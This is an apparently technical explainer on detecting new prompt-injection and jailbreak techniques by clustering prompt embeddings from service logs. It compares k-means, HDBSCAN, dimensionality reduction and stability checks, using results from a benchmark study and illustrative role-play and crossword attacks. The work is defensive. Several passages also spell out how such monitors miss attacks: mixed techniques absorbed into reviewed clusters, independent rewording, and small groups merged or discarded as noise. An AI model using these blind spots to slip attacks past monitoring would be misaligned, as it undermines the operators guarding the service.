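They embedded the templates with F2LLM-v2-14B, once without an instruction and once with the instruction "Represent the rhetorical strategy of this text, not its topic or task." They also embedded them with Qwen3-Embedding-8B, without an instruction. Then they clustered each set of embeddings with several algorithms, including k-means and HDBSCAN. K-means divides all the records into a preset number of clusters, here 33 to match the number of techniques. HDBSCAN groups records in dense regions, without a preset number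 of clusters, and labels the rest as noise.

| Embedding | Algorithm | Clusters | Noise points | Silhouette | NMI | ARI | AMI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| F2LLM with instruction | k-means | 33 | None | 0.122 | 0.609 | 0.387 | 0.514 |
| F2LLM without instruction | k-means | 33 | None | 0.091 | 0.490 | 0.137 | 0.363 |
| Qwen3 without instruction | k-means | 33 | None | 0.088 | 0.410 | 0.055 | 0.261 |
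| F2LLM with instruction | HDBSCAN | 2 | 7% | 0.333 | 0.116 | 0.027 | 0.093 |
| F2LLM without instruction | HDBSCAN | 4 | 70% | 0.319 | 0.190 | 0.050 | 0.135 |
| Qwen3 without instruction | HDBSCAN | 16 | 81% | 0.403 | 0.100 | −0.023 | 0.014 |

With k-means, adding a one-sentence instruction raised AMI from 0.363 to 0.514. The researchers conclude that instructing a model matters more than its size. Their comparison only partly supports this because they did not give the second model the instruction, so they could not tell how much it would have improved.

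They also grouped the templates by source benchmark, without any embedding, and compared these groups with the labels. This gave an AMI of 0.40, because each benchmark uses some techniques repeatedly. Averaged over five runs, clustering scored 0.51 with the instructed embedding but only 0.34 with the uninstructed one, worse than grouping by benchmark.

Most of the instruction's advantage came from one benchmark, ASB, which supplied 2,000 of the 4,663 templates by combining five wrappers with 400 tool names. When the researchers scored only the other 2,663 templates, average AMI fell to 0.37 with the instruction and 0.33 without it, while grouping by benchmark scored 0.32. The instruction's lead over the uninstructed model shrank from 0.17 to 0.04.

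HDBSCAN did badly with all three embeddings. It treated 70% of the templates as noise without the instruction and 81% with the second model. With the instruction it discarded only 7%, but it put nearly everything else into two clusters. HDBSCAN is designed to find dense regions like those Damianakis and Psounis conjectured, and it did not find them here.

Operators have no technique labels for their own traffic and may rely on the silhouette score to choose between clusterings, but it can mislead them. The clustering with the highest silhouette in the table, 0.403, has the lowest AMI, 0.014. HDBSCAN's silhouette covers only the records it keeps, so an algorithm can score well by discarding the difficult ones. Among the clusterings that assigned every template, a higher silhouette went with better agreement. The score is therefore most useful for comparing embeddings while the algorithm and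 the number of clusters stay the same.

### The same technique in a stranger's words

Damianakis and Psounis also counted how often two templates ended up in the same cluster, both in the 33-cluster groupings and in the ten clusters that k-means formed on a two-dimensional map of the instructed embeddings. The table gives the percentage of pairs that shared a cluster.

| Pair of templates | Map, 10 clusters | Instructed, 33 clusters | Uninstructed, 33 clusters |
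|---|---|---|---|
| Same benchmark, same techniques | 97.8% | 47.8% | 19.5% |
| Same benchmark, different techniques | 39.3% | 9.3% | 11.1% |
| Different benchmarks, same techniques | 0.3% | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| Different benchmarks, different techniques | 1.3% | 0.2% | 0.9% |
| Random pair | 14.9% | 4.8% | 4.1% |

Within a benchmark, the map kept templates with the same techniques together in 98% of cases. In ASB, for example, the templates fell into three clusters that contained the same 400 tool names and differed only in the techniques of their wrappers. But the 98% overstates how well the map groups techniques, because ten large clusters keep more pairs together than 33 smaller ones. The researchers also chose the mapping method that agreed best with their labels, which an operator looking for an unknown technique wouldn't have.

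Pairs of templates from different benchmarks that used identical techniques shared a cluster in 0.3% of cases, compared with 15% for random pairs. This rate was no higher than for cross-benchmark pairs with different techniques, so sharing techniques did not bring the templates closer together. A few large benchmarks supply many of these pairs. For instance, two of the map's biggest clusters consist mainly of plain commands with added emphasis, but one comes from ASB and the other from two other benchmarks. The 0.3% may therefore reflect such plain attacks more than distinctive ones like a role-play.

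The templates in a benchmark tend to share authors, setting and phrasing. If differences in wording between benchmarks can separate prompts that use the same technique, differences in wording between attackers may do so too. For example, one reader might invent the crossword trick and post it online. If other readers copy the prompt and change the novel, their prompts will probably form a cluster. But if someone hears about the trick and writes a prompt from scratch, perhaps in another style or language, that prompt may be far from the cluster. The library could then see several tiny clusters, or a few noise points, instead of one cluster for the technique.

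The gap between benchmarks probably exaggerates the problem for a single service, because one benchmark may attack an email assistant and another a web browser, while everyone who attacks the library's assistant is using the same application and asking about stories. Many attackers also copy existing prompts, as the templates on JailbreakChat show. The experiment gives more reason to expect clustering to catch an attack that spreads by copying than one that several people worded independently.

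### Payloads and mixed techniques in live logs

The PIAtlas experiment replaced the payloads with placeholders, but real prompts contain payloads. Each of ASB's 400 requests appears in five templates, one for each wrapper. Damianakis and Psounis point out that with the requests filled in, an embedding model that captures meaning could have grouped the five templates by their shared request. In the four-prompt example, filling in the payloads raises *s*. The placeholders did not remove every clue to the request, because the tool names left in ASB's templates matched the requests one to one.

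An operator can try to remove the payloads before embedding, using a language model like the one Piet and colleagues used for active monitoring. That model was usually right, but it was tested mostly on jailbreaks built as reusable templates, and many attacks have no clear boundary between technique and payload. If a reader writes a whole scene in which the butler discusses the colonel's death with the cook, the story both disguises the question and forms part of it. A safer approach is to keep two representations of each record, one of the full prompt and one of the technique alone, and compare the clusters they produce.

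Attacks also combine techniques. Damianakis and Psounis sort their 34 techniques into six classes, according to which part of the text the attacker changes, such as its apparent source or the reason it gives for complying. The median benchmark template used three techniques from two classes. About 38% of the templates used techniques from only one class, 77% from one or two, and none from more than five.

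Attackers facing a live defence combined more classes in each template. The researchers labelled a sample of 4,000 templates from LLMail-Inject, a competition in which people tried to get past the defences of a simulated email assistant. Only 4% of the sample used a single class, and 23% used one or two. Some form of obfuscation appeared in 69% of the sample, compared with 5% of the benchmark templates.

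Clustering algorithms like k-means and HDBSCAN put each record in at most one cluster, even if it uses several techniques. If a prompt asks the model to play a gossiping butler who sets a crossword, it may be grouped with other butler prompts, with other crossword prompts or with neither, depending on which part takes up more of the text. A new technique that first appears inside an old role-play could therefore go unnoticed in a cluster that staff have already reviewed and named.

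## Grouping records without labels

Once every record has an embedding, the library can measure the distance between any two prompts. A clustering rule then groups the records by these distances, and different rules give different clusters from the same records. The choice of rule matters most for a new attack, which may begin as a handful of prompts among thousands of familiar ones.

Clustering programs often use straight-line distance instead of cosine similarity. Both rank pairs of records in the same order if the program first scales every embedding to length 1, because the squared distance between two records is then 2 minus twice their cosine similarity.

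### K-means

K-means divides the records into *k* clusters, and the operator chooses *k*. Each cluster has a *centroid*, the average of its records' embeddings. The algorithm tries to make this total as small as possible:

total = sum, over all records, of (distance from the record to its cluster's centroid)²

Finding the exact minimum is too slow for large collections, so programs use an approximate procedure. It starts with *k* provisional centroids and repeats two steps:

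1. Assign each record to the nearest centroid.
2. Move each centroid to the average of the records assigned to it.

The procedure stops when no record changes cluster. Neither step can increase the total, but the final total depends on where the centroids start and may not be the lowest possible. For this reason, *Clustering*, from the guide to the Python machine-learning library scikit-learn, describes running the procedure several times or starting with centroids that are far apart.

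The operator has to set *k* in advance and can't choose it by minimizing the total, which keeps falling as clusters are added and reaches zero when every record has its own cluster. *Accelerated Hierarchical Density Clustering* (McInnes and Healy, 2017) describes the rules for choosing *k*, including the silhouette, as often subjective and hard to apply. The choice is harder still when looking for unknown attacks, because the number of attack techniques is one of the things the operator is trying to find out.

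Step 1 also cannot leave a record out, so the library's page of random characters would join the nearest cluster, even if that cluster was far away. McInnes and Healy call this *partitioning* and use *clustering* only for methods that look for natural groups and may leave some records ungrouped.

Clustering can merge a small new attack into a larger group nearby. Suppose 1,000 genuine crossword questions are spread evenly along a line from 0 to 10, and ten prompts that use the crossword trick lie together at 12. He (2024) explains in *Imbalanced Data Clustering using Equilibrium K-Means* that, with two clusters, minimising the total squared distance from points to their centroids is the same as maximising the product of the two cluster sizes and the squared distance between the centroids.

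| Possible clusters | Product of sizes | Distance between centroids | Score to maximise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine questions; attacks | 1,000 × 10 | 7 | 490,000 |
| Lower half of the questions; upper half and attacks | 500 × 510 | 5.09 | About 6.6 million |

K-means will split the genuine questions roughly in half and group the ten attacks with about 500 of them. A separate cluster for the attacks would score better only if they lay at about 33 or farther out. Their distance from the nearest genuine question would then be more than twice the full range of the genuine questions. Researchers call this tendency towards clusters of similar size the *uniform effect*.

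A larger *k* reduces the problem. *Clustering of imbalanced high-dimensional media data* (2017) applied k-means to three groups of unequal size. With *k* at 3, the correct number, the algorithm mixed records from the large group with the small ones. Raising *k* to 6 isolated both small groups but divided the large one into four. In the crossword example, *k* has to reach 7 before the lowest total gives the attacks their own cluster, and staff then also have six clusters of harmless questions to read.

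In one proposed version of k-means, the records around each centroid push the other centroids away, which keeps the centroids from crowding into the largest group. In tests covering 20 datasets, it did much better than ordinary k-means on groups of unequal size, but these were general clustering datasets, not collections of prompts.

### HDBSCAN, worked through on seven prompts

HDBSCAN groups records that are crowded together and leaves out the records between groups. The operator sets the minimum cluster size and the *neighbour count*, the number of neighbours the algorithm uses to measure crowding.

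Suppose the library has three butler prompts at positions 1, 2 and 3 on a line, three crossword prompts at 8, 9 and 10, and one prompt with an unfamiliar trick at 20. The minimum cluster size is three and the neighbour count is two.

The algorithm measures each record's **core distance**, which is the distance to its second nearest neighbour, not counting the record itself. A short core distance means the record is in a crowded area.

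| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Core distance | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 11 |

For every pair of records, the algorithm computes the **mutual reachability distance**, which is the largest of the two records' core distances and the direct distance between them.

- For 1 and 2, it is the largest of 2, 1 and 1, which is 2.
- For 3 and 8, it is the largest of 2, 2 and 5, which is 5.
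- For 10 and 20, it is the largest of 2, 11 and 10, which is 11.

This keeps isolated records far from other records. Without it, a single stray record in the wrong place can join two separate groups, according to the tutorial for hdbscan, a Python implementation of the algorithm.

The algorithm then builds a **minimum spanning tree**, the set of links that connects all the records with the smallest total length. The seven records have 21 possible links, and the tree uses six: 1–2, 2–3, 8–9 and 9–10, each of length 2; 3–8, of length 5; and 10–20, of length 11.

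Removing the links from longest to shortest splits the records into a hierarchy of groups. The prompt at 20 splits off at a distance of 11. The butler prompts separate from the crossword prompts at 5, and both groups of three split into single records at 2.

**Pruning.** A split counts only if both sides have at least three records, the minimum cluster size. When the prompt at 20 leaves the cluster, the other six therefore continue as the same cluster. The split at 5 counts because it produces two groups of three.

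**Selection by stability.** The algorithm now has to choose between the two triples and the larger cluster that contains every record. It uses density, defined as 1 divided by distance. For each record in a cluster, it subtracts the density at which the cluster appeared from the density at which the record left. The sum of these differences is the cluster's *stability*.

Each triple appears at a distance of 5 and splits up at 2, so its stability is 3 × (1/2 − 1/5) = 0.9. The two triples have a combined stability of 1.8. The cluster of all seven records starts at a density of 0. Six records leave it at a density of 1/5 and one leaves at 1/11, so its stability is about 1.29. The algorithm selects the triples because their combined stability is higher.

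**Noise points.** The prompt at 20 belongs to neither selected cluster, so it becomes a noise point.

HDBSCAN can place a stray record in a cluster instead of marking it as noise. If the last prompt had been at 13, it would still have been attached to the crossword prompts when they separated from the butler prompts. HDBSCAN would have included it in the crossword cluster, with a low membership strength because it left early. Reviewers should check these strengths before treating every record in a cluster as the same attack.

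### Changing the minimum cluster size

With a minimum cluster size of two, the seven prompts give the same result as with three. With a minimum of four, both triples are too small to be clusters, so hdbscan ignores the split between them. The only candidate left is the cluster containing all seven prompts, which hdbscan does not return by default, so it labels every prompt as noise even though the two groups are clear.

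Now suppose a second prompt with the unfamiliar trick arrives, at 21. With a minimum cluster size of two, the pair ought to form a cluster, but each prompt has only one close neighbour. The second nearest neighbour of both is the crossword prompt at 10, so their core distances are 10 and 11. Their mutual reachability distance is therefore 11, although they are only 1 apart, so the algorithm labels both as noise. Lowering the neighbour count to one reduces that distance to 1 and makes the pair a cluster.

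| Prompts | Neighbour count | Minimum cluster size | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven | 2 | 2 or 3 | Two triples, one noise point |
| Seven | 2 | 4 | Seven noise points |
| Eight | 2 | 2 | Two triples, two noise points |
| Eight | 1 | 2 | Two triples and the new pair |
| Eight | 1 | 3 | Two triples, two noise points |

In hdbscan the neighbour count, min_samples, equals the minimum cluster size unless the operator sets it separately, so an operator can easily change both without meaning to. In an example from the hdbscan guide to choosing parameters, raising the minimum cluster size from 15 to 60 on a collection of handwritten digits left two clusters and labelled most of the digits as noise. With min_samples kept at 15, the same increase removed only the smaller clusters and left most of the original ones.

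The hdbscan documentation is also inconsistent about how to count neighbours. The *API Reference* includes the record itself in min_samples, while the tutorial leaves it out. This hardly matters for clusters of hundreds of records, but it can determine whether a new attack with two or three known uses forms a cluster. An operator should therefore test the version it uses on a small example like this one.

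A very low minimum cluster size can instead split one dense group into many small clusters. Malzer and Baum (2019), in *A Hybrid Approach To Hierarchical Density-based Cluster Selection*, clustered about 2,800 pickup and drop-off locations requested by passengers of a shared-ride service. A minimum size of four preserved small groups along quiet streets but broke the area around the train station into many tiny clusters. A popular jailbreak template with hundreds of slightly different copies could break up in the same way and fill the review queue with versions of one known attack. To prevent this, Malzer and Baum set a distance threshold below which a cluster cannot split further.

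The opposite problem is one huge cluster. Selection by stability tends to return one or two large clusters and a few small ones, much as HDBSCAN did with the instructed embeddings in the PIAtlas experiment. For this case, the hdbscan guide recommends *leaf* selection, which takes the smallest candidate clusters at the ends of the hierarchy. It would suit an operator looking for a new variation inside a familiar group, though it would leave more clusters to read.

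### Shortening the embeddings first

HDBSCAN works poorly on long embeddings. According to hdbscan's *Frequently Asked Questions*, it generally does well with up to 50 or 100 dimensions (numbers per record), but common embeddings have several times more. As the number of dimensions grows, more records are needed for dense regions to stand out from sparse ones. Operators therefore often shorten the embeddings before clustering, a step called *dimensionality reduction*.

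*Principal component analysis* (PCA) finds the direction in which the records vary most, then the direction of greatest remaining variation at right angles to it, and so on. It describes each record by its position along the first few directions and discards the rest. Discarding a direction never increases the distance between records, so neighbours stay close, but separate groups can overlap if they differed mainly in a discarded direction.

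PCA is more likely to discard a direction that separates a small group from the rest, because small groups contribute little variation. If two equal halves of a collection lie a distance *d* apart in some direction, the difference adds 0.25 × *d*² to the variance. If ten records in a thousand lie the same distance from the rest, it adds 0.0099 × *d*², about 25 times less. PCA may therefore keep a direction that separates novels from television dramas and discard the one that separates a new trick from everything else.

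*Uniform Manifold Approximation and Projection* (UMAP) links each record to its nearest neighbours, then arranges the records in fewer dimensions so that linked records stay close. The operator sets the number of neighbours, how tightly records may pack together, and the number of dimensions in the result. UMAP can reveal small groups that PCA would lose, but it does not preserve the original densities, as *Shapley-based Explainable AI for Clustering Applications in Fault Diagnosis and Prognosis* (2023) points out. HDBSCAN finds clusters by density, so some of the clusters it finds in UMAP's output may be products of the rearrangement.

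*Out-of-Distribution Detection via Channelwise Feature Aggregation in Neural Network-Based Receivers* (2025) clustered internal data from a neural network used in a radio receiver, with and without UMAP. With UMAP, about 24,000 samples fell into 1,176 clusters that had no clear physical meaning. Without it, about 19,000 samples fell into 139 clusters that were easier to interpret. The paper suggests that UMAP may have split continuous regions. On prompt data, this kind of splitting could make one familiar attack look like several new ones.

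UMAP can also hide a group. In simulations with 1,000 records each, *Statistical power for cluster analysis* (2020) found that UMAP generally moved weakly separated groups closer together and well separated groups further apart. A new attack technique that differs only slightly from a known one may therefore end up closer to the known one than in the original embedding.

The position of a group on a UMAP plot is equally unreliable. *ClusterGraph* (2024) examined a plot of protein measurements from mice in which one cluster looked like an outlier. In the original data, that cluster was not an outlier, but another near the centre of the plot was far from the rest. UMAP is also partly random. *Why Can't I See My Clusters?* (2025) shows two runs with the same settings, only one of which put stray points from one class in the middle of another.

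These studies give good reasons to keep the full embeddings and check each interesting cluster against them. If the records in a supposed new attack are no closer to each other in the full embedding than to records of a known attack, UMAP probably created the gap between the two groups. None of the studies used attacks on language models, so they don't show how often UMAP would mislead an operator.

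### The BERTopic recipe

Prakash's guide combines these methods in a way that is typical of language-model monitoring. It uses BERTopic, a program that finds topics in collections of text, and its main steps are as follows:

1. Join each prompt and its response into one text and compute an embedding with a small model.
2. Shorten the embeddings with UMAP, for example to two or five numbers.
3. Cluster them with HDBSCAN, using a minimum cluster size of 10.
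4. List the words that are frequent in each cluster and uncommon in the others, a calculation called class-based TF-IDF.
5. Have staff name the clusters from these words and some sample records, and merge any that describe the same failure.

Prakash demonstrates this on 500 records from ToxicChat, a public collection, and warns that small changes to UMAP's neighbour setting or the minimum cluster size can change the clusters dramatically. The demonstration's settings are therefore a starting point that operators need to test on their own traffic. For example, a minimum cluster size of 10 is 2% of 500 records but 0.001% of a million. *UMAP* (2018), the paper that introduced the method, also warns that results can suffer with fewer than 500 records, and Prakash's sample is right at that limit.

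The recipe is meant to find failures of all kinds, including leaked personal data and invented facts, and some of its choices are less suitable for finding new attack techniques. Adding the response to the prompt probably gives the payload more weight, because the response to a successful attack is mostly about the payload. The characteristic words will often name the payload too, as in "colonel, library, murderer", which doesn't mention a butler or a crossword. Prakash also advises marking overly small clusters as noise, which keeps a dashboard readable but could discard the first few uses of a new technique.

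### Linking similar prompts

An operator can also group prompts by setting a *similarity threshold*. A program links each pair of prompts whose similarity exceeds the threshold, then treats each connected set of prompts as a cluster. Prompts without links stay on their own.

The method is easy to explain to reviewers, but chains of links can join prompts that have little in common. If prompts A and C each have a cosine similarity of 0.8 with prompt B, their similarity to each other can be as low as 0.28. A few prompts that mix old and new tricks could therefore link a new attack to a known one.

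The best similarity threshold varies with the attack. A high threshold may group only copies of a template, while one low enough to group independently worded prompts may also join unrelated attacks. Using one threshold everywhere resembles cutting HDBSCAN's hierarchy at a single distance, but HDBSCAN can also select clusters at different distances in different parts of the data.

*LLM-Guided Lifecycle-Aware Clustering of Multi-Turn Customer Support Conversations* (Pattnayak, Chowdhuri and colleagues, 2026) describes a cloud-computing provider's production system for customer support, which uses different thresholds for different tasks. The system uses a similarity of 0.95 to identify repeated complaints within one chat and counts them once. If the centres of two clusters have a similarity above 0.92, a language model decides whether to merge them. Complaints that match no existing cluster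 wait in a pool until there are at least ten similar ones. Such a pool would also suit attack prompts, because it keeps this week's noise points for comparison with next week's. The numbers depend on the embedding model, so another operator should test them before using them.

*Community detection* uses the same network of links but looks for groups with many links inside and few to the outside. *Do Anything Now*, an early study of shared jailbreaks, grouped its prompts this way. Common algorithms such as Louvain search for the grouping with the highest *modularity*. Each group's contribution to modularity is the share of all links that lie inside it, minus the share expected there if the links were random. The expected share is the square of the group's share of all link ends. Modularity is the sum of these contributions.

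Suppose three butler prompts all link to each other, three crossword prompts do too, and one link joins a butler prompt to a crossword prompt. That makes seven links with 14 ends. Each triple contains three links and seven link ends, so splitting the triples into two groups gives a modularity of 2 × (3/7 − (7/14)²), or about 0.36. Putting all six prompts in one group gives 1 − 1 = 0. Community detection therefore separates the two attacks, although a plain threshold would have joined them.

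This advantage can disappear as the network grows. Merging two groups raises modularity when the number of links between them exceeds the product of their link-end counts divided by twice the number of links in the whole network. For the two triples this figure is 7 × 7 / (2 × 7) = 3.5, which is more than the single link between them, so they stay separate. In a network with 1,000 links, the figure for the same triples falls to about 0.02, and merging them gives the higher score. This happens once the network has 25 links. An operator with a large network can counter the effect with a *resolution* setting, which increases the subtracted part and produces smaller groups.

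### Comparing the methods

A million records form about 500 billion pairs, so a method that works well on a sample can require too much computation on the full set. The original version of HDBSCAN compares every pair. McInnes and Healy's version avoids most of these comparisons, and they expect its average running time to grow roughly in proportion to *N* log *N* for *N* records. The actual growth depends on the data, and *FISHDBC* (2019) notes that the faster version works only with certain distance measures. Threshold and community methods also need to avoid comparing every pair, usually by using an index that finds each record's approximate nearest neighbours. Linking each of a million records to ten neighbours produces a network with at most ten million links.

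| Method | What the operator sets | Outliers | Cost for a million records | Small new group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| K-means | Number of clusters | Join the nearest cluster | Moderate: a billion distances per pass with 1,000 clusters | Joins a large neighbour unless it is far away or *k* is high |
| HDBSCAN | Minimum cluster size and neighbour count | Mostly become noise points | High in the original version, moderate in the faster one if embeddings are short | Forms a cluster if it is dense and large enough for both settings |
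| PCA before clustering | Number of dimensions | May lose what made them unusual | Low | May merge with another group |
| UMAP before clustering | Number of neighbours, packing and number of dimensions | May move into or out of a cluster | Moderate, but makes HDBSCAN cheaper | May stand out more, merge or break up |
| Similarity threshold | Threshold | Stay unlinked | Very high for all pairs, moderate with an index | Can form with two records, but a chain may join it to an old attack |
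| Community detection | Which prompts to link, and resolution | Stay alone if unlinked | As for a threshold, plus the search for groups | Stays separate without outside links, but may merge if it has any |

K-means with 33 clusters matched the techniques in PIAtlas much better than HDBSCAN did, even though HDBSCAN seems the best match for the problem because it doesn't need a preset number of clusters and can leave odd records unclustered. The test used benchmark templates with a known list of techniques, so the result doesn't show which method would find a new attack sooner. An operator could reasonably run both, k-means with a high *k* and HDBSCAN with low minimums, and prioritize small groups that appear in both.

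### When one prompt belongs in two clusters

Operators normally use all these methods with *hard assignment*, which puts each record in at most one cluster. This is a problem for prompts that combine two techniques, like the butler who sets a crossword. In an idealised embedding that ignores payloads and places the two techniques at right angles, the mixed prompt has a similarity of 0.71 with both plain butler prompts and plain crossword prompts, so a small difference in wording can decide where it goes.

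If many people send the mixed prompt, it may form a cluster of its own. This is useful when the combination is itself the new attack, but when one of the combined techniques is new, it splits the evidence for that technique across groups. Suppose the crossword trick appears eight times on its own and eight times with each of three familiar techniques. With a minimum cluster size of ten, all four groups could end up as noise, even though the trick was used 32 times. This is a real concern because the 34 techniques in the PIAtlas catalogue allow 6,579 different combinations of one, two or three.

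*Soft assignment* gives a record a degree of membership in each cluster. In fuzzy k-means, the degrees for each record add up to 1. With the usual setting, a record at distance 1 from the butler centroid and 2 from the crossword centroid belongs 80% to the butler cluster and 20% to the crossword cluster. A mixed prompt halfway between the centroids gets 50% for each. So does a page of random characters that is equally far from both, because the degrees must add up to 1 however distant the record is. An operator would also have to look at the distances to tell these two records apart. Fuzzy k-means has also been found to have a stronger uniform effect than ordinary k-means, which makes it a poor choice for finding small new groups.

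Another solution is to divide the record before clustering. Pattnayak and colleagues had a language model separate each support chat into individual complaints, so a chat about a crashed virtual machine and an unreachable storage service became two records. They obtained almost 148,200 distinct complaints from 90,048 chats. The model's extraction had an F1 score of 0.84 out of 1 on 150 sections of chat that two experts had annotated. F1 penalizes both missed complaints and wrongly added ones.

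Attack techniques are harder to separate than complaints, because one sentence can contain several techniques. A model could still describe each technique separately, and the operator could cluster the descriptions instead of the prompts. One prompt would then appear in several clusters, so staff would have to measure the size of an attack by counting prompts and accounts, not descriptions. The prompt about a butler who sets a crossword would appear in both the butler cluster and the crossword cluster, and a reviewer who had stopped reading butler prompts could still find it among the crosswords.

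## Telling an emerging attack from noise

Clustering the library's ten prompts produced three groups, few enough for staff to read them all. A large service can end up with thousands of groups, so it needs a way to choose which to read first. A coherent cluster isn't necessarily an emerging attack, as the parents' questions showed.

The operator has to test whether a cluster is real, growing and new. Most methods for this come from general statistics and from public health, where officials watch hospital records for outbreaks. Much less evidence comes from language model logs.

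### Checking that the cluster is real

A clustering algorithm can return clusters from data that have none. K-means with *k* set to 3 will divide evenly scattered records into three clusters. HDBSCAN can leave records unclustered, but random points always have some denser patches, which it may return as clusters if the minimum cluster size is low. Reducing the embeddings' dimensions can create more false clusters, a risk noted in UMAP's documentation.

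Some statistics measure whether a whole collection has any clusters. The *Hopkins statistic* compares the distances between records and their nearest neighbours with the distances from random locations to the nearest record. As used in *Group Communication Analysis* (2018), a study of the roles people take in online discussions, it is about 0.5 for random data and closer to 0 for clustered data. A random test set there scored 0.51.

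*An Effective and Efficient Approach for Clusterability Evaluation* (2016) instead tests whether the distances between pairs of points concentrate around more than one value, as they should when some pairs share a cluster and others don't. It compares two tests that give different results on structureless data with a few outliers. The *dip test* ignores the outliers, while *Silverman's test* treats them as small clusters. An operator looking for small new attacks would probably prefer Silverman's test. But a log of flagged records is likely to pass either test because the known attacks already form clusters, so a pass is no evidence that a particular new cluster is real.

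To check a single cluster, the operator can change the clustering slightly, run it again and see whether a similar cluster appears. The usual measure of similarity is the *Jaccard overlap*, the number of records that two clusters share divided by the number that appear in either. Suppose a cluster has ten records, the most similar cluster in the second run has twelve, and they share eight. Together they contain fourteen different records, so the overlap is 8/14, or about 0.57.

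One way to vary the run is to change the records. R Documentation's *Clusterwise cluster stability assessment by resampling* describes a program by the statistician Christian Hennig that does this with a *bootstrap*. The program draws records at random, allowing repeats, until the sample is as large as the original set. It then clusters the sample and finds the best match for each original cluster, ideally repeating the process 100 times. A real, stable cluster should have an average overlap with its matches of at least 0.75, and one above 0.85 is highly stable. Between 0.6 and 0.75, there may be a pattern, but it is unclear which records belong to it. Clusters below 0.6 are not trustworthy.

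Clusters of text can meet this standard. In *LLmFPCA-detect* (2025), three clusters from Amazon reviews had average overlaps of 77%, 91% and 76%, and two from Wikipedia data had 94% and 87%. But these clusters were few and broad, and an operator looking for new attacks will have many small ones.

Bootstrapping tends to understate the stability of small clusters. On average, a bootstrap sample contains only about 63% of the original records, because some are drawn more than once, and Hennig's program ignores the repeats by default. A cluster of three records therefore keeps all three in only about a quarter of the samples (0.63³ ≈ 0.25). With a minimum cluster size of three, HDBSCAN will usually lose the cluster in the other samples, however similar its prompts are. Drawing 90% of the records without repeats is a fairer test, because it keeps all three about 73% of the time.

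Von Luxburg (2010) points out in *Clustering stability* that changing the data too much in a stability test destroys the structure, but changing it too little makes every clustering look stable. Matching groups between runs can also fail, as it sometimes did for the smallest groups in *Cities cluster into growth regimes that propagate shocks* (2026), which sorted 8,808 urban areas into 17 groups and matched each to one group in every bootstrap run. Eleven of the 17 had an average overlap above 0.70, but only four also stayed stable across different clustering methods.

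Two percentages help to show why a cluster scores badly. One is the share of a known group's members that land in the cluster, and the other is the share of the cluster that those members make up. *Robust Clustering of the Local Milky Way Stellar Kinematic Substructures* (2022) counts a group of stars as recovered if both are above 50%. If ten crossword attacks all land in a cluster of 510, the first figure is 100% and the second is 2%, so the clustering kept the attacks together but merged them with a much larger group.

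The operator should also change the random seed, the number that fixes a program's random choices. *TriTopic* (2026), which introduces a rival method, reports an adjusted Rand index of only about 0.72 between runs of standard topic-clustering programs. For BERTopic, *Holistic Evaluations of Topic Models* (2025) traces the differences between runs to UMAP and HDBSCAN. HDBSCAN normally returns the same clusters from the same input, so when only the seed changes, UMAP is the likelier cause. Always using the same seed makes the results repeatable but hides this instability. The operator should also vary the number of neighbours and the minimum cluster size. If the crossword cluster appears at a minimum of four but not at three or five, staff have little reason to trust it.

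### Stable clusters can still be wrong

K-means can make the same mistake on every run. In an example from von Luxburg, the data have three clusters, two of them close together. With *k* set to 2, an ideal version of k-means always merges the close pair, so the result is stable even though the number of clusters is wrong. Similarly, k-means might merge the library's crossword attacks with the genuine crossword questions every time.

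Wycik, Tang and colleagues (2026) write in *Cluster Analysis with Resampling for Validation and Exploration (CARVE)* that simple groupings are often the most stable and the least informative. So their program adds a second check: it trains a classifier to recognise the clusters found in one part of the data, applies it to the rest, and compares its predictions with a fresh clustering of the rest. The program also scores each cluster and each record separately, because a clustering can contain both reliable and doubtful groups. They tested it on simulated data and biological measurements.

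Another check is to cluster artificial data that have no structure and see whether the real clusters look any better. Tibshirani, Walther and Hastie proposed the *gap statistic* for this in *Estimating the number of clusters in a data set* (2001). It compares how tightly the real records cluster with how tightly structureless ones would. R Documentation's *Gap Statistic for Estimating the Number of Clusters* describes a version that scatters the artificial records evenly through a box covering the range of the real ones. Wycik and colleagues cite work in which the statistic greatly overestimated the number of clusters in cancer data.

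An even scatter is also a weak comparison for prompts. Embeddings of real text never fill such a box evenly, so almost any clustering of them should beat it. Von Luxburg describes a slightly better reference, which shuffles the values at each position in the embeddings separately across records. This keeps the range of values at each position but destroys the combinations that represented each prompt. A month of the operator's own traffic with no reported new attacks would be a harder comparison, since it would show how many clusters of the same size and tightness appear in such a month.

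An ordinary significance test can't show that a cluster is real either. Suppose 100 records lie evenly along a line from 0 to 10 and an algorithm cuts them at 5. The two halves average 2.5 and 7.5, about 17 standard errors apart, so a standard test will find a highly significant difference even though the records don't form two groups. *Hierarchical Clustering With Confidence* (2025) calls using the same data to find clusters and to validate them *double dipping*.

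*Selective Inference for Hierarchical Clustering* (Gao, Bien and Witten, 2020) shows that collecting new records doesn't stop clustering from making structureless data look like separate groups. If the operator splits 100 new records at 5 again, the halves will be just as far apart. The paper presents a corrected test that accounts for how the clustering chose the groups. Roughly, the test calculates how often structureless data that led to the same clusters would have centres this far apart.

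*Selective inference for k-means clustering* (Chen and Witten, 2022) did the same for k-means. These corrections require knowing how the records vary within a cluster. *Selective Inference for Clustering Under Unknown Covariance* (2026) finds a trade-off between avoiding false positives and detecting real groups when this variation must be estimated from the data. The tests also assume statistical models that text embeddings may not fit. For most operators, the more practical use of new records is to cluster them from scratch and see whether the same group appears.

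### Matching this week's clusters to last week's

To tell whether a cluster is growing, the operator has to match it to a cluster from an earlier run. Algorithms number clusters arbitrarily, so cluster 14 on Monday may be unrelated to cluster 14 on Tuesday.

The simplest solution is to keep last month's centroids and assign each new record to the nearest one. This makes counts easy to compare between months, but a new attack has no centroid, so its prompts join the nearest old cluster. Staff may then see unexplained growth in, for example, a cluster of ordinary crossword questions. Setting a maximum distance helps, because staff can hold records that are too far from every centroid in a separate pool.

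*Incremental assignment* also lets the clusters change. In the customer-support system that Pattnayak and colleagues describe, a program picks the five existing clusters closest to a new complaint, and a language model chooses one of them or none. If a cluster's average distance from its centroid rises at least two standard deviations above its earlier average, and the quality scores for its part of the service are also poor, a language model splits the cluster. The system archives small clusters that have received no complaints for 30 days. It also labels recently formed clusters with rising activity as "emerging", and 68% of these became established topics within 30 days. This suggests that the label picked out lasting problems, but for attacks the same result would mean that people had kept using them for a month.

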